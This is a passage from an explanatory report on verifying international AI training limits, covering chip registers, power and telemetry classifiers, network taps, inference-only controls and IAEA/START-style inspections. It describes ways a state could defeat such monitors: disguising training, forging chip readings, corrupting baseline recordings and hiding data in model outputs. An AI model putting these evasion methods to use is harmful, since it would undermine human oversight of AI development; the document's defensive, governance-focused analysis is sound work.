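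Export controls make this harder to resolve. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that computing power is already contested because some countries restrict sales of the most important hardware. A government that had obtained chips despite such restrictions would have to admit it when registering them. It might hide them even if it intended to respect the limit on training, unless the agreement promised not to punish it.

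Chips sold before the register existed are a larger problem, because governments may be unable to find many of them. They could trace some through sales records and inspections of known data centres, but they could reliably rule out only training runs too large for any chips they missed.

The table shows how much training hidden chips could do in a year if each one worked at the speed DeepSeek achieved:

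| Missing chips (H100-equivalents) | Possible training in a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1×10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs | About three DeepSeek-V3 runs |
| 10,000 | 1.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs | About a fifth of the Grok 4 run |
| 100,000 | 1.1×10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs | About two Grok 4 runs |

If the limit were 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, the verifier would have to be confident that no party had more than about 46,000 missing chips, or 0.3% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January estimate. A party hiding that many chips would need a large data centre to house them, which might be easier to find than the chips themselves.

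Splitting a run across many sites would make the buildings harder to find. Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could train very large models this way, although less efficiently than in one place. The run would still use chip-hours, and more of them, so a complete register would cover it as well as any other run, but a register of only large data centres would not. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and limiting how much unregistered hardware anyone may own.

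Shavit would exempt individuals who buy data-centre chips from monitoring as long as they hold only a small fraction of the total. This exemption is riskier if developers can combine chips in many places. In that case, the verifier has to consider how much training all the exempt chips could do together.

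## Can sensors and network taps show what a data centre is running?

In tests on single chips, sensors have detected most training, including most attempts to disguise it. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could in principle let a verifier check everything a data centre sends out. However, nobody seems to have publicly shown that either works on a full-size data centre.

A verifier can take measurements without trusting the owner's chips or software by clamping its own sensor around a power cable or tapping a network cable itself. This helps because a register of chips doesn't show what they are doing, and the owner controls the logs that should show it.

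### Recognising training by its power draw

During inference, when a finished model is answering questions, a chip only runs the model, but during training it also calculates changes to the weights and then updates them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that training is easiest to recognise by the weight update. The chip probably spends most of the update waiting for its memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

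In one experiment, researchers clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not among those examples.

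The pair then disguised the training in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without seeing examples of them, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a hidden run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The owner would have to account for those extra chip-hours too.

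A probe might reveal more than the owner agreed to disclose. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. A probe that sampled less often would probably leak less and might work nearly as well. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one in 256 measurements.

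### Using the chip's own readings

AI chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use, so a verifier could collect this data without installing sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training, and it misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time.

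The classifier worked almost perfectly on undisguised jobs, even when tested on a type of chip that the researchers had left out of its examples. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once. This is encouraging for treaties, because any run large enough to matter would use thousands of chips.

The classifier did worst when the people hiding the training had studied how an earlier version worked. Detection then fell to 43–87% for disguises that the updated version had not been trained on. A government with capable spies might well obtain the classifier, so a verifier shouldn't dismiss these results as unrealistic.

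A more basic weakness is that the owner could forge these readings, like the chip's activity counters, or replay old ones from a permitted job. Improving the classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that chips would need to protect and sign their readings, which requires much the same secure hardware as weight snapshots. An outside probe does not need this hardware, but the verifier needs physical access and probably staff constantly on site.

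### Learning only what is allowed

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss a disguise that wasn't in those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried having the owner declare what a chip will run. The verifier records the chip doing that work, and a detector flags anything that looks different from that recording.

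Kimpson also clamped a coil around the power cables of an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating text. The detector divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each one by how unusual it looked compared with the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work would exceed it. The detector raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold, so that isolated oddities would not trigger it.

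The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had learned from no examples of training. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. The alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

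The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text. That period was so short, however, that the true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour.

| Method | Hardware tested | Accuracy or false alarms | Lowest detection of disguised training | What the verifier depends on |
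|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% | Genuine readings |
| Outside probe, using examples of training | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48%, or 98% with the extra rule | Examples that resemble the real disguise |
| Outside probe, using only declared work | One H200 | One alarm in 8.8 hours | 99.9% | A complete and honest recording of declared work |

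The table does not show that Kimpson's method is the best. The test left out the type of disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies, and none of the disguises was designed to fool this detector.

### When the monitor fails silently

Kimpson found that mistakes in the recordings of declared work can disable the monitor without anyone noticing. The monitor uses some of these recordings to learn what is normal and others to set the alarm threshold. In one test, Kimpson left the idle chip out of the first set but kept it in the second. Idling then looked so unusual that the threshold rose high enough to allow both idling and training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, the same result an honest site would produce.

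An owner could cause the same failure on purpose by training during the recordings, and a small amount of training was enough. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely. They would also have to record over several days, because a detector based on a few minutes of one day's text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

Inspectors can test a monitor by running training they know about. A broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of this training, while a working one flagged 100%. However, a monitor with a slightly raised threshold can pass the test by catching obvious training and still miss disguised training.

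An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The method therefore suits a data centre that runs a few approved models better than a public cloud, where thousands of customers run whatever they like.

Scale is the largest uncertainty. Kimpson tested one chip running one model with 168 million weights, about a tenth the size of Open-1B. If every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. They could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger thousands at once, but the study did not test this. In related work, Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected hidden training from the power draw of a whole data centre, but only in a simulation.

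### Tapping the network

Power draw can suggest that a chip is training, but not which model it is training or on what data. To determine that, the verifier needs to check the data itself. The verifier can use network taps to record hashes of the traffic entering and leaving the data centre, while the owner keeps the originals. A secure cluster can then re-run random samples, as it would for a training record, to check whether the declared inputs produce the recorded outputs.

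*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for the gateway that would do the recording. The design avoids the problem of hidden backdoors by not requiring a processor that both sides trust. The gateway uses optical splitters, simple glass components that divide the light in a cable so that each side gets a copy. The owner can confirm that only hashes go to the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the gateway is following the rules.

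The gateway also has to prevent the owner from hiding messages in the traffic. Network packets contain some numbers that are supposed to be random, and whoever chooses them could use them as a code. The two sides therefore choose them together: each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number. The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

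Checking samples takes relatively little work. About 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who had misreported 0.1% of the records, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Because of rounding differences, the verifier has to accept slightly different answers, and an owner could hide information in those differences. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would nearly eliminate this leak. According to the paper, DeepSeek has released software for this that supposedly slows inference very little.

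Nobody has built this gateway, but the team has simulated it in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable into a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans up packets at that speed, and the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two companies, Ulyssean and Amodo, have each built prototypes of simpler taps.

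Even a perfect gateway would only control what leaves the building. An owner could still train a forbidden model inside and send out short, valuable results, such as the answer to a scientific question. To catch the training, the verifier would also have to tap the much faster cables between the chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unsolved problems with this, including whether the light would still be strong enough after the tap splits it and whether manufacturers could produce enough equipment in time.

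The two sides also have to agree on who controls the computers that repeat the work. If the verifier does, the owner's secrets might leak. Limiting the connection to one kilobit a second would protect the model, since a terabyte would take about 250 years to send, but a one-page description of a new training method would take only about 16 seconds. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing these checks on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a possible alternative once the technology matures. It also keeps the recording separate from the checking, so the same taps could be used to check several rules. Governments might therefore be able to install taps while still negotiating what to limit.

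### Allowing inference but not training

A verifier could restrict the machines so that they are useful only for inference, instead of working out what a data centre is doing. Proposals for inference-only verification combine limits on the connections between racks (cabinets of chips), regular memory wipes, and replay of sampled outputs.

**Bandwidth limits.** Large training runs use many copies of a model, which have to exchange their proposed weight changes after every step, whereas copies that only answer questions have no changes to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of changes is about 1.3 terabytes, and a typical step might take ten seconds, so training would need roughly 100 gigabytes a second. A rack of 72 chips generating 10,000 tokens a second each would need only about 1.4 megabytes a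 second to send its answers.

In a test on two servers with two older Nvidia chips each, training sent about one gigabyte a second between the servers, while inference sent about ten kilobytes a second. The proposed limit is one megabyte a second, at which sending R1's changes once would take more than two weeks. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 0.7 megabytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so the rules would need an exception for loading.

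Researchers have developed training methods that require much less communication, originally to train models over ordinary internet connections. One such method cut the traffic in the test from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At the proposed limit, sending even 100 gigabytes would take more than a day. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit would still work against this method, but their largest training run used a model with 8 billion weights. It is hard to know how well these methods would work for a frontier model, or how much they will improve.

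Their prototype also depends on software that the owner installs. Under a treaty, the limit would have to be in hardware that the verifier could inspect. Amodo has built a prototype that uses special network cards to limit the bandwidth of individual trays of chips.

**Memory wiping.** A rack might still train slowly by itself and save up its changes to send later. Regularly wiping its memory would destroy this progress, and the rack could then load only approved weights. If wipes were five minutes apart, a rack limited to sending one megabyte a second could send only 300 megabytes between wipes, or 0.03% of a one-terabyte model.

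The owner has to prove that the wipe happened. One way is to fill the memory with data the verifier chooses, then check that the rack can return randomly selected pieces very quickly. A rack that still held its old data would have no room for the new data and would fail.

Wiping a rack's storage is still far too slow. Amodo's initial test reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough for a hundred one-terabyte models. That space appears to be spare capacity inside the storage drives that the rest of the computer normally cannot reach. Moving the drives out of the racks would avoid that problem and might cut the time to under an hour, which is still much longer than the few minutes some proposals call for.

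A verifier could replay a sample of outputs, recomputing them to check whether they came from an approved model. But the verifier also needs to know that the declared program is really inference, and reading the code could expose the owner's secrets. In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this exposure. The owner first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. Any output must then be reproducible from these and a small additional input, with little computation.

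Ordinary inference easily meets these conditions. Even a prompt of a million tokens takes up only about two megabytes. A training step does not meet them, because it starts from partly trained weights and other temporary numbers that are not in the commitment. For a very large model, these might add up to 10–20 terabytes, at least five million times as much as the prompt. The verifier could rule out training by checking sizes and amounts of computation, without reading the code. Like the other two measures, this still has to be shown to work in a real data centre.

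### Should governments start with inference?

The main argument for starting with inference is that countries could stop large training runs without giving up the AI services they already use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready today. A pause on training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Once ready, the tools would let the data centres reopen, which would make an agreement cheaper and perhaps more likely.

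The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* includes inference-only checks in a much larger proposal. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and to delay its development until 2040. The plan would remove the fast network between racks, wipe their memory regularly, and record and replay their traffic.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that the measures don't have to work forever. It estimates that any one of several restrictions, such as wipes every few minutes, would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and that developers would need at least a year to find a workaround, if they could find one at all. Installing the restrictions might take about another year, so governments would have about two years to develop something better. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying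 rules on data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

The one-year estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for new training methods. *Pacing the Frontier* warns about automated AI research, which makes this assumption questionable. Automated researchers run on inference, so they could keep working under these restrictions. They could not test their ideas with large training runs on the monitored chips, but they could still come up with better methods, including ones that need less communication.

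Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training from inference, because generating the model's attempts is itself inference. An agreement would have to specify whether a data centre may produce data for training elsewhere. If it may, undeclared chips become more useful, because they would only have to do the rest of the work.

Those undeclared chips also limit how much the restrictions can achieve. If 0.1% of the world's chips escaped monitoring, slowing training on all the others by a factor of 1,000 would leave the two groups with equal training capacity. Slowing the monitored chips further would make little difference. Inference-only verification therefore looks useful mainly as a temporary measure, and only alongside a fairly complete register of chips. Cankaya suggests starting with a small inference-only demonstration, which would replace some of these estimates with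 measurements.

### Could a cloud provider vouch for a training run?

A developer that rents its chips has an easier way to prove its claims to the public than one that owns them. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between owners, who control the whole machine, and cloud customers, who control only their own software. A customer cannot easily falsify readings that the provider collects from outside that software, so the provider could act as an independent witness without a treaty or new chips.

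If the team behind Open-1B had rented its 48 H100s, the provider could have signed a statement that those chips did work resembling training for about four weeks, or 32,000 chip-hours. Such a statement would make it much harder for a developer to understate the cost of training a model, and would provide the independent evidence of chip-hours that the earlier check of DeepSeek-V3 lacked.

Power and temperature readings cannot show which data the developer used or which model resulted. The provider could also log hashes of the training data as it arrived and of the checkpoints as the chips saved them, and an auditor could then re-run a few segments between checkpoints. The logs and re-runs together would be good evidence that the data and checkpoints appeared in the recorded order and that training on that data produced those checkpoints. They would not cover training on another company's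 chips.

The provider would also need a reason to be honest. It earns money from the developer, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models as well as renting out chips. Customers might still find a large provider's signature more convincing than the developer's, since the provider has a reputation to protect. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya expects verification to have commercial uses too, such as proving to customers that they are getting answers from the model they paid for. If so, providers might install some of the equipment before governments ask.

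Developers that own their data centres would have to bring in someone else to take the measurements. A rival state would also have little reason to trust a cloud provider's signature, because the provider's government could order it to sign a false record.

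## What do inspections add, and how far does the comparison with arms control hold?

Inspections let a verifier look for data centres a state has not declared, and they can partly make up for monitoring technology that is not ready. Arms control offers tested methods for both. These methods suit AI chips fairly well, because inspectors can count chips, but they do not suit trained models or better training techniques, because anyone who has those can copy them.

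### Looking for hidden data centres

Chip inspections, sensors and network taps cover only the chips the verifier knows about. To establish completeness, the verifier also needs evidence that the prover has no secret data centre. A search can prove that one exists, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examine ten ways to detect unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres. They sort them by what the suspected state has to allow:

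| Group | What it depends on | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Little or no access to the suspected state | Satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Access-dependent methods | The suspected state's permission | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Rules about advanced chips | Chips that reveal their location or report their own activity |

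A government can start using national technical means on its own, before any agreement exists. Their chance of finding a hidden data centre depends largely on its size. In the earlier example, a party with about 46,000 unregistered H100s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in a year. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so these chips would use about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 27,000 American homes. Servers and cooling would add to that, and an infrared satellite might detect the heat.

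But many other buildings are hot and use a lot of power. An aluminium smelter can use ten times as much, and a state could hide the chips inside an existing factory or divide them among several sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. They also point out that locating a data centre does not show what it is doing. A verifier can use satellite images to justify asking for a visit, but still has to visit to find out what is inside.

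Employees may be a better source. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it that year. With only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. A state would also choose people it trusted and threaten them with severe punishment, so the real chances could be much lower.

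### Why use six layers?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no large hidden collections of chips. A party that wanted to cheat would sensibly pick the task at which the verifier is weakest. If the verifier had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the cheat would build a hidden one, and raising the 95% to 99% would make no difference.

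A cheat could also split a violation between a declared data centre and a hidden one. If the limit were 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs and the verifier could detect only violations of at least that size, the cheat could exceed it by doing 3×10<sup>26</sup> in each place. To catch this, the verifier would need a lower threshold for each place.

The proposed solution combines six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could cover all four tasks by itself if fully developed.

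| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips log traces of what they do | The verifier may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
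| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Several mediocre layers of verification can together provide good coverage. If each independently had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, two would have a 64% chance and all six would have a 95% chance.

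That calculation assumes the layers fail independently. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", but some could easily fail together. A state that staffed a secret project with a few dozen committed officers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and would probably make the project harder for spies to penetrate. Network taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a backdoor in that cluster could defeat both.

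The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation and could provide some assurance early. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### What would inspectors do on site?

States may not have to replace their AI chips to make them verifiable. Under one scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, engineers would build simple monitoring devices and install them in existing data centres, and the two sides would create a mutually verified data centre for private checks, much like Shavit's jointly trusted cluster. But Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for small mobile devices, such as AI-enabled weapons, to face severe political obstacles.

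Until this equipment exists, states could follow Scher and Thiergart's advice and give inspectors more access instead. In practice, that might look like this:

| Missing technology | What inspectors could do instead | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with trustworthy logs | Stay on site, film the server halls and examine random chips | Every large site needs permanent staff |
| Hardware that limits traffic between racks | Unplug the fast cables between racks and seal the sockets | Some permitted work becomes slow or impossible |
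| Computers that can check code privately | Read the code and job records, and question the engineers | Inspectors learn trade secrets |
| Any reliable way to tell what a chip is running | Switch the chips off and seal their power supply | Nobody can use the chips |

The last method is crude, but inspectors can use it without understanding AI. They can confirm in a few seconds that a server has no power, whereas a disguised training run may fool a classifier that monitors the server's power draw. The method suits an emergency halt to training much better than a permanent agreement, because idle chips would soon become hard to afford.

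Inspectors could also check that a declared site has no undeclared part. If the power supply delivers 100 megawatts and the chips, cooling and other equipment they have seen account for only 60, they could ask to see where the rest goes. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself.

### Nuclear safeguards and the lesson of Iraq

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It compares what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what the agency learns elsewhere, such as from news reports or other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

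Each facility submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, including the type, amount, location and form. The agency then draws up a balance for a given period:

Unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships out 150 kg and ends the year with 1,040 kg. The balance is 10 kg short. That could be a measurement error or a theft, so the agency has to judge whether the plant's scales are imprecise enough to explain it. Inspectors measure some items themselves. They also seal containers and install cameras so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

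This works only for material the agency knows about. Before 1991, its inspectors mostly visited sites that countries had declared, and Iraq exploited this. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in buildings they had not been visiting at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research site they inspected regularly.

In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, typically with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for dust, because tiny particles of enriched uranium can remain in a building for years after a state has removed the equipment.

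The case of Iraq applies directly to AI, because a state could provide accurate training transcripts for every declared data centre while training a forbidden model in the building next door. An AI agreement would therefore need something like the Additional Protocol from the start.

However, some of the agency's tools have no good equivalent for training runs. Forbidden training leaves no dust to sample, so once the owner had removed the chips and storage drives, an inspector might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply. Stocks are also easier to recheck than activity. Inspectors who doubt a figure can weigh uranium again or recount chips, but nobody can measure what a chip was doing last March unless something recorded it at the time.

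Krawec compares 24 IAEA tools with possible versions for AI and discusses three in detail. A database of public information, such as patents, shipping records and company announcements, rates highest for feasibility, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA updates its own database twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand.

Voluntary reporting, in which companies disclose more than the law requires, rates in the middle. States already report voluntarily to the IAEA, for example by sending extra trade data. The agency can compare these reports with its inspectors' findings, but there are usually no similar findings against which to check a developer's voluntary statement.

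A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low because no international body has the power to demand one, though the list would not be especially hard to write.

### Counting missiles under START

The START treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. The two sides told each other how many missiles and bombers they had and where they kept them, then visited each other's bases to check.

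Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

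Several of the methods proposed for AI have the same structure. The prover commits to a complete declaration, the verifier then picks a sample, and the check reveals little beyond whether the declaration was true. Under the first START treaty, the United States also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, to monitor what left it. Shavit similarly proposes counting chips as they leave the production line, although a chip is much easier to smuggle out than a missile.

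Short-notice inspections would work for some AI violations but not others. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 46,000 chips would weigh about 750 tonnes. A state could not easily clear them out of a building overnight without attracting attention. But it could stop a forbidden run and load a permitted model in minutes. Even on an unannounced visit, inspectors would therefore need records made before they arrived, such as snapshots logged on the chips.

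States can also easily lose access to each other's sites, as they did under New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. During those years, each side had to rely much more on its own satellites and intelligence.

### Three inspections or seven?

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, partly because they disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake.

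Neither three nor seven inspections would have guaranteed finding a secret test. Suppose one of 50 ambiguous tremors in a year was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the two offers would still have differed only in degree. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

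Governments would face the same kind of choice with AI. In the earlier chip example, inspecting about 125 chips a month gave a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, and inspecting about 250 gave a 99% chance. These probabilities can be calculated, but politicians have to decide whether a one-in-ten risk of missing the run is tolerable. They would also have to decide how to respond to ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, first asking for an explanation, then moving to focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and finally imposing a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

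The negotiators eventually banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could make the same compromise by covering only what states can verify without much access. For example, it might limit the construction of very large data centres but not what happens inside them. But countries carried on testing underground for decades, and developers would probably carry on training in whatever way the agreement allowed.

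### Where the comparison is weakest

The case for treating chips like nuclear material is reasonably strong, because chips are physical objects, a few factories make nearly all of them, and a large training run needs thousands. The comparison is weaker for the trained model, since a one-terabyte model fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a missile, but if a state deletes a forbidden model in front of them, they cannot know whether it kept a copy.

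Inspectors therefore have to detect a training run early. With 560,000 chips, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 30 days at DeepSeek-V3's utilisation, so a monthly inspection might expose it only after the owner had the weights. The owner would still need many chips to use the model on a large scale, which gives inspectors another chance to notice, but a few copies might be enough for some dangerous purposes.

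Better training methods create a different problem, because they reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs would take about 5.6×10<sup>25</sup> after two years. About 5,100 hidden chips could then do what used to require 46,000, and the smaller data centre would be much easier to hide. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

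The strategic situation may also be less favourable than it was for nuclear arms control. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on an acceptance of parity, since each side could destroy the other and neither expected that to change. In AI, one side might believe that a temporary lead could become permanent, and it would then have little reason to let the other monitor its progress.

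The current rivalry shows signs of this. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Amodei, in an essay calling for a slowdown, also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Washington could see a limit as giving up an advantage, while Beijing could see it as being kept in second place.

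In Daley's own, more modest test case, the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but could still carry them out. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing. The leader would give up less than under a cap, but might still refuse if it expected to win outright.

### Could inspectors avoid learning secrets?

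Giving inspectors enough access to reassure one state may put the other at risk. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are, which makes them easier to target. Similarly, an inspector who reads code in a data centre to rule out forbidden training may learn how to train a better model in their own country.

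Daley argues that solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose two states agree to share detailed power measurements because they show little except whether a chip is training. A few years later, better AI analysis might recover details of a model's design from the same data. The owner would then want to share less, which would leave the verifier less certain. Politicians who opposed the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more access.

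Optimists reply that computers can do the sensitive part of the work, as in Shavit's cluster. An article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, argues that privacy-preserving computation would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without seeing each other's secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong similarly calls for independent checks that do not expose weights or trade secrets.

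According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined on at least one pilot that ran confidential safety tests on secure hardware. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of this hardware. A company and a friendly government may accept that risk, but rival states would want something stronger.

These techniques protect the files used in a check, but they do less to protect what inspectors see when they walk through the building, such as how many chips there are and how the owner connects and cools them. Covers and agreed routes could hide some of this, as at missile bases, but inspectors can't check what the owner hides.

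Baker (2023) makes a broader case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. After reviewing three types of nuclear agreement, Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties with AI could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control has managed, if governments prepare. They would need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They should also set up an inspection system early, even if it is incomplete, with legal powers that they could quickly extend if the political will appeared. The IAEA's history supports starting early. The agency already had inspectors, procedures and relationships with governments when Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered, and it still took six years to adopt the Additional Protocol.

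### What are experts proposing?

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that one country can check about another (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections would presumably belong to the first, mathematical proofs to the second, and equipment such as network taps to the third. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

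MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, less than a third of the computation in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. It would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At DeepSeek-V3's utilisation, 16 H100s would take almost six years to reach the training limit, so a single unmonitored group would pose little risk of breaking it. Many groups working together could reach it much faster.

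The draft also addresses improvements in training methods by banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban fills a gap, but inspectors would find it harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few researchers can test a promising idea on a small computer or just discuss it. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

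*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario setting out Plan A, includes a branch in which inspectors miss about 500,000 H100-equivalents that China secretly keeps, at a time when the world has about 200 million. This hidden compute is only 0.25% of the total, but at DeepSeek-V3's utilisation it could complete about 11 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. The 500,000 figure is an assumption in the scenario, not a measurement of how many chips inspectors would miss.

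The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project of this size to fall well behind the monitored ones, because it would have far fewer chips. It also thinks the project would very likely be discovered eventually, though it is less sure of this. But Plan A would make all AI research public, so the hidden project could use everyone else's discoveries. How dangerous it became would depend heavily on whether progress comes mainly from more computing power, as the scenario assumes, or from better ideas.

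### Has any government agreed to AI inspections?

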